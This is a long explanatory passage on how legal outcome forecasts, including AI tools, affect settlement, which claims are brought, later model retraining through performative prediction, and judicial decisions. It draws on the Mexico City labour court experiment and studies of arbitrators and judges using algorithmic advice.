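Whether a shared forecast leads to settlement also depends on who pays the legal costs. In the examples so far, each side pays its own, which Gans calls the American rule. Under the English rule, the loser pays both sides' costs. Gans notes that this makes settlement less likely when both sides are optimistic, so a shared forecast would have to bring their estimates closer together than under the American rule. If the owner's estimate is 70% and the insurer's is 45%, they can still settle under the American rule. Under the English rule, the owner expects to net $61,000 from a judgment and the insurer expects it to cost $58,500, so they litigate.

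### The Mexico City experiment

Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, tested how forecasts affect real disputes by giving people in Mexico City's labour court personalised predictions of how their cases would end. The detailed figures below come from the 2020 revision of their working paper. Sadka and colleagues published the final version in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2024.

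Almost all the court's cases come from workers who say they were dismissed without the legally required severance pay of at least 90 days' wages. The court received more than 35,000 cases a year and resolved fewer than 30,000. About 55% settled. More than half of the workers who won a judgment collected nothing.

In the first phase of the experiment, workers put their chance of winning at 79% on average, while employers' lawyers put their own side's chance at 68%, which implies 32% for the worker. The two sides' estimates of the worker's chance therefore differed by an average of 47 points. The researchers' model estimated that chance at 41% in the same cases.

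The forecasts came from statistical models, not a language model. Sadka and colleagues used records of 2,158 completed cases for the first phase and 5,005 for the later ones. They compared standard methods, from simple regression to random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees. They fitted each method to 70% of the cases, tested it on the rest and, for each type of prediction, chose the one that best matched the actual results. The inputs came from the worker's initial claim and included wages, hours, length of service, industry, type of lawyer and what the worker asked for.

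A member of the research team spent about five minutes explaining the predictions, which fitted on one sheet of paper. One worker's sheet showed a minimum legal entitlement of about 44,100 pesos and an expected payout of 18,700. It also showed a 65% chance of settlement, with an average payment of about 26,000 pesos.

The experiment had three phases:

1. Between March and May 2016, the researchers randomly chose which of 636 cases in one section of the court would get forecasts. The cases were at various stages, and both sides received the same sheet.
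2. Between October 2016 and February 2017, they extended the experiment to 1,096 cases at their first hearing in five sections of the court. This time they randomly chose the days on which to provide forecasts.
3. From May 2017 to August 2018, they worked with 1,929 dismissed workers who had come to the court for information and had not yet filed a case. Only the worker saw the forecast, and the day of the visit determined who got one.

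In the second phase, both sides saw the expected settlement amount, but each also saw a different warning about continuing the case. The worker's sheet showed how often workers collected nothing, and the employer's showed how much workers collected on average when they won. Court conciliators, who help parties negotiate, had suggested this design. Because the warnings differed, the second phase didn't test the effect of a shared forecast alone.

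### Settlement rates

The table gives the share of cases that settled on the day of the hearing, except in the third phase, where it covers settlements within two months.

| Group | Settled without a forecast | Increase with a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, all cases | 6.2% | 5.2 points |
| Phase 2, all cases | 16.5% | 3.9 points |
| Phases 1 and 2, worker present | 23.0% | 15.0 points |
| Phase 3, before filing | 38.7% | 6.4 points |

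The increase in the second phase was just short of significance even at the lenient 10% level. When the worker was present, the evidence from the two phases combined is much stronger (p = 0.01). When the worker was absent, the increase was only 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. Sadka and colleagues say in the published version that the forecasts nearly doubled settlement rates. But workers attended only 18% of the hearings, so this effect comes from a small part of the sample.

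Workers who attend hearings may differ from those who don't. To check whether this explained the result, Sadka and colleagues relied on the court's random assignment of hearing times, since workers were more likely to attend the earliest and latest hearings. Adjusting for attendance in this way hardly changed the difference the worker's presence made.

The researchers think the explanation lies in the relationship between workers and their lawyers. Private lawyers typically charged about $100 to file a case and took 30% of any recovery. A lawyer with dozens of cases can lose some and wait years for a large award in another, but a worker who has just lost a job has only one case and needs the money sooner. The lawyer therefore has a reason not to pass on a forecast that would make the client want to settle. The forecasts raised the same-day settlement rate by about 21 percentage points when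 a worker with a private lawyer was present. They had no significant effect for workers with public lawyers, who earn a fixed salary, but there were only 132 such cases.

The forecasts may not have been the only cause. In the first phase, after explaining the sheet, the researchers also asked the parties whether they wanted to delay the hearing and negotiate with a conciliator. A separate group whom the researchers encouraged to meet a conciliator also settled nearly twice as often when the worker was there, according to *Information and mediation to improve labor courts* by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised experiments. Telling people about conciliation doesn't seem to have been enough, because a leaflet that advertised the service without a forecast had no effect.

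In the third phase, showing the forecast only to workers still increased settlement. Workers began with an average estimate of 89% and lowered it by six points after seeing the forecast. This small change moved them towards their employers' view, as in the example where the owner privately sees a discouraging forecast. If the model gave these workers about the same 33% chance as it gave workers in the second phase, they moved only about a tenth of the way towards it.

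Most parties also didn't adopt the suggested payment. Among cases that settled, 29% of those with a forecast ended within 25% of the predicted amount, compared with 24% of those without one.

### Did the effect last?

The evidence that the forecast raised settlement in the long run is weaker than the evidence for its immediate effect. Some workers who settled on the day might have settled later anyway. Among workers who had been present, the forecast raised the settlement rate by 15 points on the day and by 8.7 points after 42 months, when the effect was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.16). The working paper's long-run figure of 11 points is larger because it is the difference between the effects with and without the worker present, and the forecast seems to have slightly reduced settlement when the worker was absent.

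Sadka and colleagues adjusted for factors such as the section of the court, and their estimates imply that forecasts had almost no long-run effect across all cases, because most workers weren't at the hearing. The unadjusted differences are larger. By 2020, 48% of cases with forecasts had settled, against 41% of those without. Rulings that left the worker with no award were less common with forecasts, at 20% against 27%. The researchers infer that the extra settlements mostly replaced defeats in court. But first-hearing cases from the second phase made up 71% of the forecast group and only about half of the comparison group, which could explain some of the difference.

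### Were workers better off?

The forecasts had no significant effect on the average amount workers were due, after allowing for legal fees and delay. When Sadka and colleagues used a measure that gives small payments more weight, they found a significant gain among workers who had been present. Fewer of these workers got either nothing or a very large award. A typical worker probably benefited, but some with strong claims may have settled for less than a judge would have awarded.

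This comparison may understate the benefit of settling because it counts everything judges awarded, including money that employers never paid. Workers who settled also got their money sooner. Among workers with private lawyers who were present, cases ended almost four months earlier on average.

Workers in the third phase reported similar benefits. Two months after seeing a forecast, they were less likely than the comparison group to have stopped paying a basic bill such as electricity or rent, and less likely to have lacked money for food. Each difference was about seven percentage points.

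The forecasts reflected how the court worked in practice, including its failures. If workers had recovered little because they couldn't prove they were paid in cash, the model predicted low recoveries for other workers too. This helps a worker choose between accepting an offer and going to that court, but it could also make an unfairly low offer look reasonable.

A 2019 Mexican reform made conciliation compulsory before a worker can take a dismissal case to court, and J-PAL says the reform drew on the experiment's finding that workers need to be present in person. Sadka and Molina (2025) found improvements in the reform's early years but also persistent problems.

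### Software that proposes a settlement

Some online systems go beyond forecasting and recommend a payment. In *Online Dispute Resolution*, Hakimov (2026) registered an experiment on such a system with a planned 3,200 participants. Pairs of strangers divided 100 points, each worth two pence. Each person had a private fallback of between 0 and 100 points, which they received if the pair reached no deal. In a lawsuit, the fallback would be what a party expects from going to judgment, after costs.

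One group bargained directly. In the other three, both people told the system how many points they wanted. If the requests added up to 100 or less, the system split any remaining points equally and recommended the result, which either person could reject. If the requests added up to more than 100, the next step depended on the group. In one, the system recommended no deal. In another, both people could revise their requests once. In the third, an algorithm used the requests to predict each person's fallback and recommended a compromise if there was room for a deal.

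Suppose two people ask for 60 and 55 points, and the algorithm predicts fallbacks of 45 and 40. A deal would give them 15 points more in total than their fallbacks. The algorithm recommends splitting that gain equally, which gives them 52.5 and 47.5.

People who know that an algorithm may rescue an excessive demand could respond by asking for more. The researchers reported in a July 8, 2026 update (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) that requests did not differ significantly with and without the algorithm, so there was no clear sign of this. They had planned to retrain the algorithm on requests from people who knew it was there, but retraining now seemed unlikely to change much, so they instead added a group of 600 people with a more aggressive algorithm.

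The new algorithm assumes that people exaggerate more. If two people ask for 80 and 60 points and the original algorithm predicts fallbacks of 62 and 46, it recommends no deal, because the fallbacks total more than 100. The new algorithm makes the gap between each request and the predicted fallback 50% larger, which lowers the fallbacks to 53 and 39. It then recommends a split of 57 and 43. If the original predictions were right, both people would do better to refuse this split.

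As of October 2026, the registry listed no results for earnings or the number of agreements, the outcomes that would show whether the algorithm helps. The experiment also leaves out much of a real dispute, since participants know exactly what their fallback is and don't have to predict what a judge will do.

In a talk at the University of Hong Kong, *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm*, Niblett (2025) described an empirical study of how settlements change when parties can see algorithmic legal forecasts as they negotiate. The talk's announcement gave no results. Niblett co-founded Blue J, which sells AI tools to tax and legal professionals.

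### Chatbots and clients' expectations

In the Mexican experiment, researchers with no stake in the cases produced the forecasts and explained their limits. A client who asks a chatbot about her claim usually does so alone, and she decides what to tell it. Lawyers complained in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* that clients' use of AI was making cases harder to settle. They said it gave clients unrealistic expectations, introduced inaccurate or irrelevant case law, and led clients to second-guess their lawyers more often.

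The first complaint matches the example in which the owner sees a flattering 85%. But these complaints are lawyers' impressions, and lawyers are more likely to remember clients who argued with them than clients who quietly accepted an offer after a discouraging answer. Clients are also sometimes right to second-guess their lawyers. In Mexico City, workers with private lawyers seem to have benefited from seeing information that their lawyers might not have passed on.

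Law firms are fairly cautious about using these tools. Bardash's *Law Firms Are Using AI as Strategy Tool, Not for Reliable Forecasts* describes a survey of AI and innovation leaders at 300 American firms in early 2026. Of those surveyed, 62% said AI could accurately predict case results, with some limitations, 17% said it wasn't accurate enough, and 21% were unsure. Lawyers more often used its predictions to look for weaknesses in their own strategy.

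The organisation that provides a forecast may have its own reasons for wanting a settlement. According to HKU Bulletin's *The Appeal of Machine Justice*, machines at Chinese courts use past judgments to estimate people's chances of success before they sue. The official purpose is access to justice, but the machines also encourage settlement, which suits a government that doesn't want people to be too litigious.

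A chatbot's forecast can depend on who is asking, even if the software isn't biased toward either side. The bakery's owner would describe the loose connection behind her oven, while the insurer would mention the staff who kept resetting the breaker. If each gave the chatbot only its own account, the forecasts would be based on different facts and could easily move their positions further apart.

The chatbot might also favour whoever is asking, even when the facts are the same. People also favour their own side. Chao, Robertson and Yokum report in *The New Settlement Tools* that people given identical facts predicted an award of $38,953 when they took the plaintiff's role and $24,426 when they took the defendant's. The plaintiffs' figure was about 60% higher.

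To test a chatbot for the same bias, a researcher could give it one complete case file many times, changing only whether the request comes from the claimant's lawyer or the defendant's. The forecasts should be the same, apart from random variation. If the claimant's forecast chance of winning averaged 70% when the claimant's lawyer asked and 50% when the defendant's lawyer asked, the 20-point difference would be due to which side asked. On a $100,000 claim, two parties who fully trusted their forecasts would disagree by $20,000 about what the claim is worth, which would use up two-thirds of the $30,000 that the bakery and the insurer could save by settling.

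## How do forecasts change which cases are brought and what the next model learns?

A lawyer who works for a share of the winnings has to forecast how a claim will turn out before accepting it. A new forecasting tool can therefore change which claims reach court, and so change the court records that developers use to build the next tool. Most of the evidence that tools affect which claims are brought comes from people with a stake in the matter, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on later tools in a real court. Researchers have shown mathematically when repeated retraining leads to a forecast that stops changing, but that forecast can fit the cases that courts decide and still be far too low for the ones that settle.

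### Which claims lawyers accept

Suppose the bakery's lawyer takes a third of any recovery and pays the $15,000 cost of reaching a judgment herself. If the chance of winning $100,000 is 60%, her expected fee is $20,000, so she accepts the case. If a tool puts the chance at 40%, her expected fee falls to about $13,300 and she turns the owner away. Ignoring settlement, she accepts a case when

P × s × J > c,

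where P is the chance of winning, s is her share, J is the sum at stake and c is her cost. She breaks even on this claim at a 45% chance. If several lawyers use similar tools and all say no, the owner may never sue, and no court record will show that her claim existed.

AI can also lead lawyers to accept more claims by making legal work cheaper. If software cuts the lawyer's cost to $8,000, she breaks even at a 24% chance of winning. At a 60% chance, the smallest claim worth taking falls from $75,000 to $40,000. Overall, lawyers might accept more claims or fewer, depending on which effect is larger.

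The insurance industry says generative AI lets claimants' firms build cases that would once have cost too much to pursue, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Making Litigation Profitable at Smaller Claim Sizes* (2026). In the same article, Ashley Fetyko, a partner at a firm that defends insurers, says claimants' firms use AI to find the cases most likely to produce huge jury awards and then concentrate on them. *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving up Verdicts, Settlements* (Rabb, 2026) reports similar complaints from defence lawyers and an insurance executive, who said some claimants' firms test their arguments on online mock juries of up to 1,200 people and search data for sympathetic jurors and courts.

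These people see the cases claimants' firms bring, but not the ones those firms refuse. They also have a reason to blame rising payouts on their opponents' methods. The most detailed story in Rabb's article is about how a firm fought a case, by quickly looking up potential jurors on its laptops, and not about why it took the case.

*Meet the legal AI startup helping David take on Goliath* (Chittum, 2026) profiles Eve, which sells case management software to small firms that represent claimants. Eve says the software frees up lawyers' time so that they can take on more clients. By the end of September 2026, its platform held more than 350,000 cases from nearly 2,000 firms. These figures don't show whether forecasts influence which clients the firms accept.

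The GAO found that litigation funders turn down nearly all the patent cases they investigate. A small change in how they rank cases could therefore change which ones get money. Insurers choose which claims to pay and which to fight, though they can't choose who sues them. There seem to be no public data on how often an AI forecast determines these choices for either group.

### More people are suing without a lawyer

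Better data exist on people who represent themselves. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share with a self-represented party had stayed near 11% for about two decades but reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where the main task is to write a clear account of the facts. It was essentially absent from patent and securities fraud cases. In a random sample of 1,600 complaints, a detector found AI-generated text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

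Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found nearly the same increase using an overlapping set of 2.8 million filings. After ChatGPT's release, self-represented plaintiffs filed 55% more cases per quarter on average, while lawyers filed 3% fewer. This doesn't clearly show that people were replacing lawyers with chatbots, because both groups filed more civil rights cases.

Cohen-Sasson also examined 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs and flagged those that read like AI-generated text, with even sentence lengths, varied wording and vocabulary that language models favour. Among complaints that didn't use a court's standard form, the flagged ones cited about a third more law than the others. But courts dismissed 61% of the flagged cases and 54% of the rest. The flagged plaintiffs also won a slightly smaller share of judgments, but that group had only 47, too few to show a real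 difference.

Shah and Levy found little change in the overall quality of self-represented cases, measured by their outcomes. The two findings are compatible, because if about a seventh of complaints are 7.5 percentage points more likely to be dismissed, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point.

Neither study can prove that AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to the tools at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. The studies are also better evidence about drafting than about forecasting. Some plaintiffs may have sued because a chatbot told them they would win, and others only because complaints had become easy to write.

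Whatever the cause, the next forecasting model will be trained on a different mix of cases. If the training data don't show which plaintiffs have lawyers, the model could treat the change in cases as a change in how judges decide.

Retraining on the newest finished cases also biases a model toward cases that end quickly. In Shah and Levy's example, half of all cases take six months and half take 18, so the average is a year. Among recently filed cases, only the short ones have finished, so cases appear to end twice as fast as before. The same bias can distort win rates. If judges dismiss weak claims quickly and good claims take longer to win, a model trained on the newest finished cases will underestimate claimants' chances. Shah and Levy reduce this bias by following every case for the same length of time and leaving out those filed too recently to be followed that long.

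### Two rounds of 1,000 disputes

An invented example shows how settlement alone can change what a model learns. It starts with 1,000 disputes, each over $100,000. Before anyone has a forecasting tool, courts decide 10% of the clear disputes (those with strong or weak claims) and 50% of the close ones. Then both sides start using accurate forecasts, which bring their expectations closer together, so more disputes settle. Courts now decide 2% of the clear disputes and 40% of the close ones.

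| Type of claim | Disputes | Chance of winning in court | Judgments before forecasts | Judgments with forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 500 | 90% | 50 | 10 |
| Close | 200 | 50% | 100 | 80 |
| Weak | 300 | 10% | 30 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 58% on average | 180 | 96 |

After forecasts are introduced, the number of judgments falls by almost half, from 180 to 96. Clear cases fall more sharply, from 80 (44% of judgments) to 16 (17%).

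The tool's forecasts of 90%, 50% and 10% are exactly right in both rounds, but its test results get worse because the parties used it to settle the cases it was best at forecasting. Picking the likelier winner in each case gives the right answer in about 68% of the first set of judgments and 57% of the second, and the tool's Brier score rises from 0.18 to 0.22. If courts had decided all 1,000 disputes, the same method would have been right in 82%. A developer might wrongly conclude from the test results that the tool had stopped working or that judges had become erratic.

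The claimants' win rate barely changes, falling from 54% to 52%, so a developer who watched only the base rate would notice almost nothing.

So far the tool has less to learn from, but the strong claims that reach court still win 90% of the time. Now suppose that in each of the ten strong claims that courts still decide, the defendant refuses to settle because they know of something damaging to the claim, such as an email that isn't yet in the file. Claimants then win only seven of the ten.

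A model retrained on these judgments has no information about the flaws, so it gives every strong claimant a 70% chance of winning. That is correct for the ten who went to court but far too low for the other 490, about 443 of whom would have won. If both sides believe the forecast and split the savings from settling equally, a strong claim that used to settle for about $90,000 now settles for about $70,000. In total, the defendants pay the 490 claimants $9.8 million less.

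Even if an experienced lawyer recognises that the forecast is too low, it may go uncorrected. Suppose she puts her client's chance of winning at 90%, while the insurer trusts the tool's 70%. Their disagreement is worth $20,000, which is less than the $30,000 the two sides would spend on reaching a judgment. They settle for between $75,000 and $85,000, so there is no judgment to show that the tool was wrong. With these costs, the forecast could be almost 30 points too low before this kind of disagreement sent a case to court.

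The error could also stop people from suing. A lawyer who takes a third of the recovery and expects to spend $25,000 on a case needs a 75% chance of winning to break even. If she relied on the retrained model, she would refuse every strong claim.

Keeping older cases slows the damage. If the developer combines the ten new judgments with the 50 from before, claimants have won 52 out of 60, and the forecast falls only to 87%. But the old cases eventually go out of date, and each new round adds more misleading judgments. The developer would also struggle to spot the problem early, because ten claims that each had a true 90% chance of winning would still produce seven or fewer wins about 7% of the time.

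### The theory of performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt set out a general theory of such loops in 2020. They write θ for the adjustable numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the data that appear once people use it. In the example, D(θ) is the set of judgments that courts produce when the parties rely on model θ. The distribution map is the rule that links each model to its data.

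If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on case z, its performative risk is its average error on the data that it helps to produce:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The model appears twice in this formula because it makes the forecasts and also influences which cases test them.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data its own use would produce. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. Stability is easier to check because the developer needs only data from the model in use, whereas finding the optimal model requires knowing how people would react to untried models.

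Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the last one produced. As the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the main theorem, this process converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far they can shift when the model changes by a given amount.
- γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model.
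- β measures how strongly a change in the data can affect the training.

Each round then brings the model closer to the stable one, multiplying the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. If any assumption fails, retraining might still converge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

When the model is a single forecast for all strong claims and the developer minimises squared error, γ equals β. The condition then means that retraining converges if the win rate in decided cases changes by less than one percentage point for each percentage-point change in the forecast.

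The win rate in decided cases might fall by half a point for each point the forecast falls. This could happen if claimants who see a lower forecast demand less and all but the most confident defendants settle, leaving weaker claims for the courts. If a 90% forecast leads to a 70% win rate, retraining lowers the forecast to 70%, then 60%, then 55%, and eventually close to 50%. At 50% the forecast matches the win rate in court, although strong claimants would still win 90% of the time if courts decided all their disputes.

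Retraining can also make the forecast swing back and forth. Suppose a low forecast leads insurers to make low offers, which claimants with strong evidence reject. If the win rate in decided cases rises by 1.5 points for every point the forecast falls, a forecast that starts two points above the stable value will be three points below it after one retraining, 4.5 points above it after the next, and so on.

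A model causes only some of the changes in its data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that this makes it easier for retraining to converge. If half of the data don't respond to the model, retraining can still converge when the other half is up to twice as sensitive to it as would otherwise be allowed. But outside changes, such as a new law or a rise in self-represented claims, can move the stable point between rounds, so the developer has to keep retraining to track it.

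### What convergence leaves out

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. This happens when ε is greater than half of γ/β. Retraining converges as long as ε is below γ/β, so when ε is between these two values, a developer who keeps retraining moves steadily towards the worst model, even though each new version fits the latest data better than the previous one.

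In legal disputes, even the optimal model could mislead people who settle, because performative risk leaves out errors about settled disputes if the data contain only judgments. A model can even score better by keeping easy cases in court. In the 1,000-dispute example, the tool had a better Brier score before anyone used it, because courts were still deciding 80 clear cases. A developer who relied on that score would prefer the parties to spend $30,000 on lawsuits whose results they could have predicted.

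Later research has made calibration easier to achieve without solving this problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a developer can always find forecasts that remain calibrated after people react to them. Nearly all earlier methods required people's reactions to change smoothly with the forecast, so they don't cover an insurer that settles every claim rated above 60%. Perdomo's method, which has no such requirement, adjusts the forecasting rule after each outcome, then makes each new forecast with a rule chosen at random from those it has used so far. The guaranteed limit on the calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of outcomes.

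Perdomo also shows why calibration isn't enough. In his example, applied here to disputes, claimants win one percentage point more often than forecast when the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less often when it is higher. Any single forecast is therefore off by one point. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help predict who will win, and the Brier score is about 0.25. If the forecaster always said 0%, claimants would win only 1% of the time and the score would be about 0.01. That forecast is far more accurate, but only because it makes almost every claimant lose. Neither calibration nor accuracy determines which outcomes are desirable, so somebody has to decide that.

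Perdomo's guarantee assumes the forecaster eventually sees the outcome of every case. That is realistic for forecasts of how disputes will end, provided someone records the settlements. It isn't realistic for forecasts of who would win in court, because nobody learns who would have won the disputes that end without a verdict. The guarantee also assumes that forecasts don't change the information the model receives about each case, but a tool that influences which clients lawyers accept will change the claims it later has to forecast.

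In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) propose conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each way people might respond. They prove that retraining can then produce a model that is both stable and correct. One condition that makes this possible is that the forecast affects the outcome only through people's response and nothing else affects both the response and the outcome.

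Despite its wording, a forecast of who will win "if the case goes to judgment" is not this kind of forecast here, because the hidden flaws in the ten strong claims break the condition. A flaw makes the defendant refuse to settle and also makes the claimant more likely to lose. A model that has no data on the flaws will still learn 70%.

### Writing for the predictor

People can also change a model's inputs to get a more favorable forecast. Researchers call this strategic classification, and the theory of performative prediction includes it as a special case. Lawyers have many chances to do this because they write many of the documents that forecasting tools use. Lera and colleagues' system, for instance, relied on the amount claimed and the text of the filings. A lawyer who knew that an insurer used such a tool could ask for a different amount or borrow phrases from complaints that had succeeded.

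Suppose half of all complaints cite the case law thoroughly and win 80% of the time, while the rest win 40%. The citations themselves make no difference to judges, but the careful lawyers who include them also tend to choose better claims. A model trained on these cases will give well-cited complaints an 80% chance of winning.

Then software makes thorough citation almost effortless, and every lawyer uses it. The model now gives every claimant an 80% chance of winning, although only 60% win on average, so insurers that trust it pay too much for weak claims. After retraining, it gives everyone 60%. Claimants with strong cases then get less than they would have before, and the model can no longer use thorough citation to tell cases apart.

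Cohen-Sasson's results suggest this could happen easily. The complaints that read like AI-generated text contained more citations than the others but failed more often. A model that had learned to associate citations with strong claims could have overestimated their chances. The plaintiffs were presumably writing for a judge, not an insurer's software, so this isn't evidence that anyone was trying to influence a forecast.

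A lawyer with access to the same tool as the insurer could test several drafts and file the one with the highest forecast. Courts can punish lawyers for making false statements, so the safest approach would be to change the wording and emphasis, and a developer would find those changes hard to detect. Some changes would raise the forecast by making the claim stronger, such as adding a newly found witness who saw the loose connection behind the bakery's oven.

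A law firm that starts using forecasts to reject weak claims will win more often even if its lawyers argue no better than before. A model that uses firms' past records might then overestimate the chance of winning a weak claim that the firm took on as a favour. This may not matter much in practice, since firms' records added little to the accuracy of Lera and colleagues' system.

### Which effects researchers have measured

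Researchers have measured some parts of this loop separately, but the part that involves retraining rests on theory.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Forecasts lead more disputes to settle | A field experiment by Sadka and colleagues in one Mexican court, with the clearest effect on the day of the hearing |
| Forecasts change which claims lawyers, insurers and funders choose | Statements by defence lawyers and software companies, without independent measurements |
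| AI tools lead more people to sue | A large rise in self-represented cases, according to Shah and Levy and Cohen-Sasson, but no proof of the cause |
| Settlement makes decided cases unrepresentative | Studies of several kinds of dispute, mostly from before modern AI |
| Retraining on the changed records makes forecasts worse | Mathematical models and invented examples |
| Lawyers write filings to suit a forecasting tool | Mathematical models and invented examples |

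The Mexican experiment comes closest to showing how forecasts change a court's records. If the extra settlements mostly replaced cases that workers would have lost, as Sadka and colleagues infer, workers would have won a larger share of the remaining judgments. A model retrained on those judgments would predict higher chances of success for workers, whereas the model in the 1,000-dispute example came to underestimate strong claims. The direction of the error depends on which disputes settle, so a developer can't correct it by moving every forecast up or down by a standard amount.

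## Can forecasts change how judges decide and how law develops?

In the retraining examples, judges kept deciding each kind of claim the same way. That may change as judges and arbitrators use AI themselves. In experiments, algorithmic advice has had a small effect on American judges' decisions and a larger one on the sentences chosen by Chinese law students. Nobody seems to have measured whether forecasts also change the law indirectly, but they could do so by discouraging people from bringing claims that will probably lose, since such claims occasionally lead a court to adopt a new rule.

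### When one system forecasts and drafts

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that runs private arbitrations, offers an AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing. Both sides must agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the process:

1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The software summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries.
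2. The software analyses the key issues, and a human arbitrator edits and comments on its work.
3. The software drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews it, revises it if necessary and issues it.

The parties never see the draft or the analysis of the key issues, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed. The association reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but it doesn't say how many cases these figures cover or how often arbitrators depart from the draft.

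In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated decision using "the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator". The user uploads material for both sides, and no human arbitrator takes part. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator*, the system's training data include the association's own cases and awards.

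Suppose the bakery and the contractor agree to use the AI Arbitrator. The owner first tries the Simulator, which predicts that she will win, and the AI Arbitrator later drafts an award in her favour. The match should give her little extra confidence that her claim is good, because the same system will nearly always give the same result on the same file. If it is right 80% of the time, it will still be right only about 80% of the time when its two results match. By comparison, two arbitrators who worked independently and were each right 80% of the time would agree in 68% of cases and be right in 94% of those.

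A shared system can also make the forecasts look more accurate than the reasoning behind them. Suppose the system misreads a contract clause in ten of 100 cases, and the arbitrators correct four of those drafts. The Simulator's forecasts would then match 96 of the 100 awards, but in six of those matches the forecast and the award would both rest on the misreading. To measure the drafts' influence on arbitrators, the association could withhold them in randomly chosen cases and check whether those awards differ more from the software's drafts than the others do.

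The Simulator and the AI Arbitrator won't always produce the same result, because the owner may describe the contractor's case less convincingly than the contractor would. Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine?* warns that the Simulator may reinforce the submitting party's version of events, and assumes that parties use it after an arbitration has started, when they have each other's arguments. But the association advertises the Simulator for use before filing, when the owner would have to guess at much of the contractor's defence.

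Wolters Kluwer contrasts the Simulator with SCC Express, a service from an arbitration institution in Stockholm. All parties must agree to use it, both sides present their case, and a human expert gives a written assessment within 21 days. The parties can agree to make the assessment binding, or appoint the expert as arbitrator to confirm it in an enforceable award. Here too, a match between assessment and award is weak evidence that the assessment was accurate, because the same person produced both. But both sides chose the arrangement and can read the expert's reasons and challenge her impartiality.

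AI drafts could improve some decisions. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) took an experiment previously run on judges and repeated it with a GPT model. The model reached the legally correct outcome in every case, compared with 52% for the judges. In *Judge AI* (2026), an earlier study by the same team, GPT-4o also followed the law more strictly than judges did and behaved more like law students. A model that follows the law this strictly would often mispredict what a judge decides on her own. If she starts from the model's draft, the forecast could become more accurate because the draft has moved her decision closer to the law.

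Drafts could also make decisions more uniform. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude chose for two fictional crimes varied significantly less than those chosen by 123 retired judges. Less variation would make sentences easier to forecast, whether or not they were fair.

### Risk scores in American courts

The best evidence on how judges respond to algorithms comes from criminal cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At each of 1,891 hearings, a judge decided whether to release an arrested person without payment or require cash bail. In about half of the hearings, chosen at random, the judge saw a recommendation based on scores for the risk that the person would miss court or commit a new crime.

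The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of hearings when the judge didn't have it and 75.5% when the judge did. The increase of 5.6 percentage points had a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The share of people who had to pay cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the recommendation and 25.6% with it. The recommendations therefore seem to have changed who had to pay more than how many did, and they didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate.

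The trial may not show how judges would respond in everyday use. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) argues that a judge's response to a score can depend on the design of the experiment. A judge who sees scores in only half her cases might treat them differently from one who sees them every day.

Scores also influenced sentencing in Virginia. An early version of Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* found that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, though judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment, partly because judges often departed from the recommendations.

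Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed this research and concluded that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They found that judges often override the scores, and saw no sign that judges rely on them too much. Some overrides are justified. In a study described in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a small fraction of bail judges did better than the algorithm.

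These results may not apply to forecasts of legal decisions. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do, and the judge still decides how to respond, whereas a forecast of the ruling answers the question she has to decide. Stiglitz reports Chief Justice John Roberts's worry that ruling against a confident prediction might take "a great deal of courage". A full draft ruling may also be harder to reject than a score, because a judge who disagrees with it has to write a replacement.

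An experiment in Pakistan comes closer to testing AI drafting. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, a legal assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The third received only the general course.

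Judges used JudgeGPT mainly for legal research and help with writing. In districts with a typical share of judges who had both the tool and the specific training, courts resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases, and appeals fell slightly. This is encouraging evidence about productivity, but it doesn't measure whether the tool changed who won. Appeals are an imperfect check on that, because a losing party may not know that the judge would have ruled differently without the tool.

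### Similar-case tools in China

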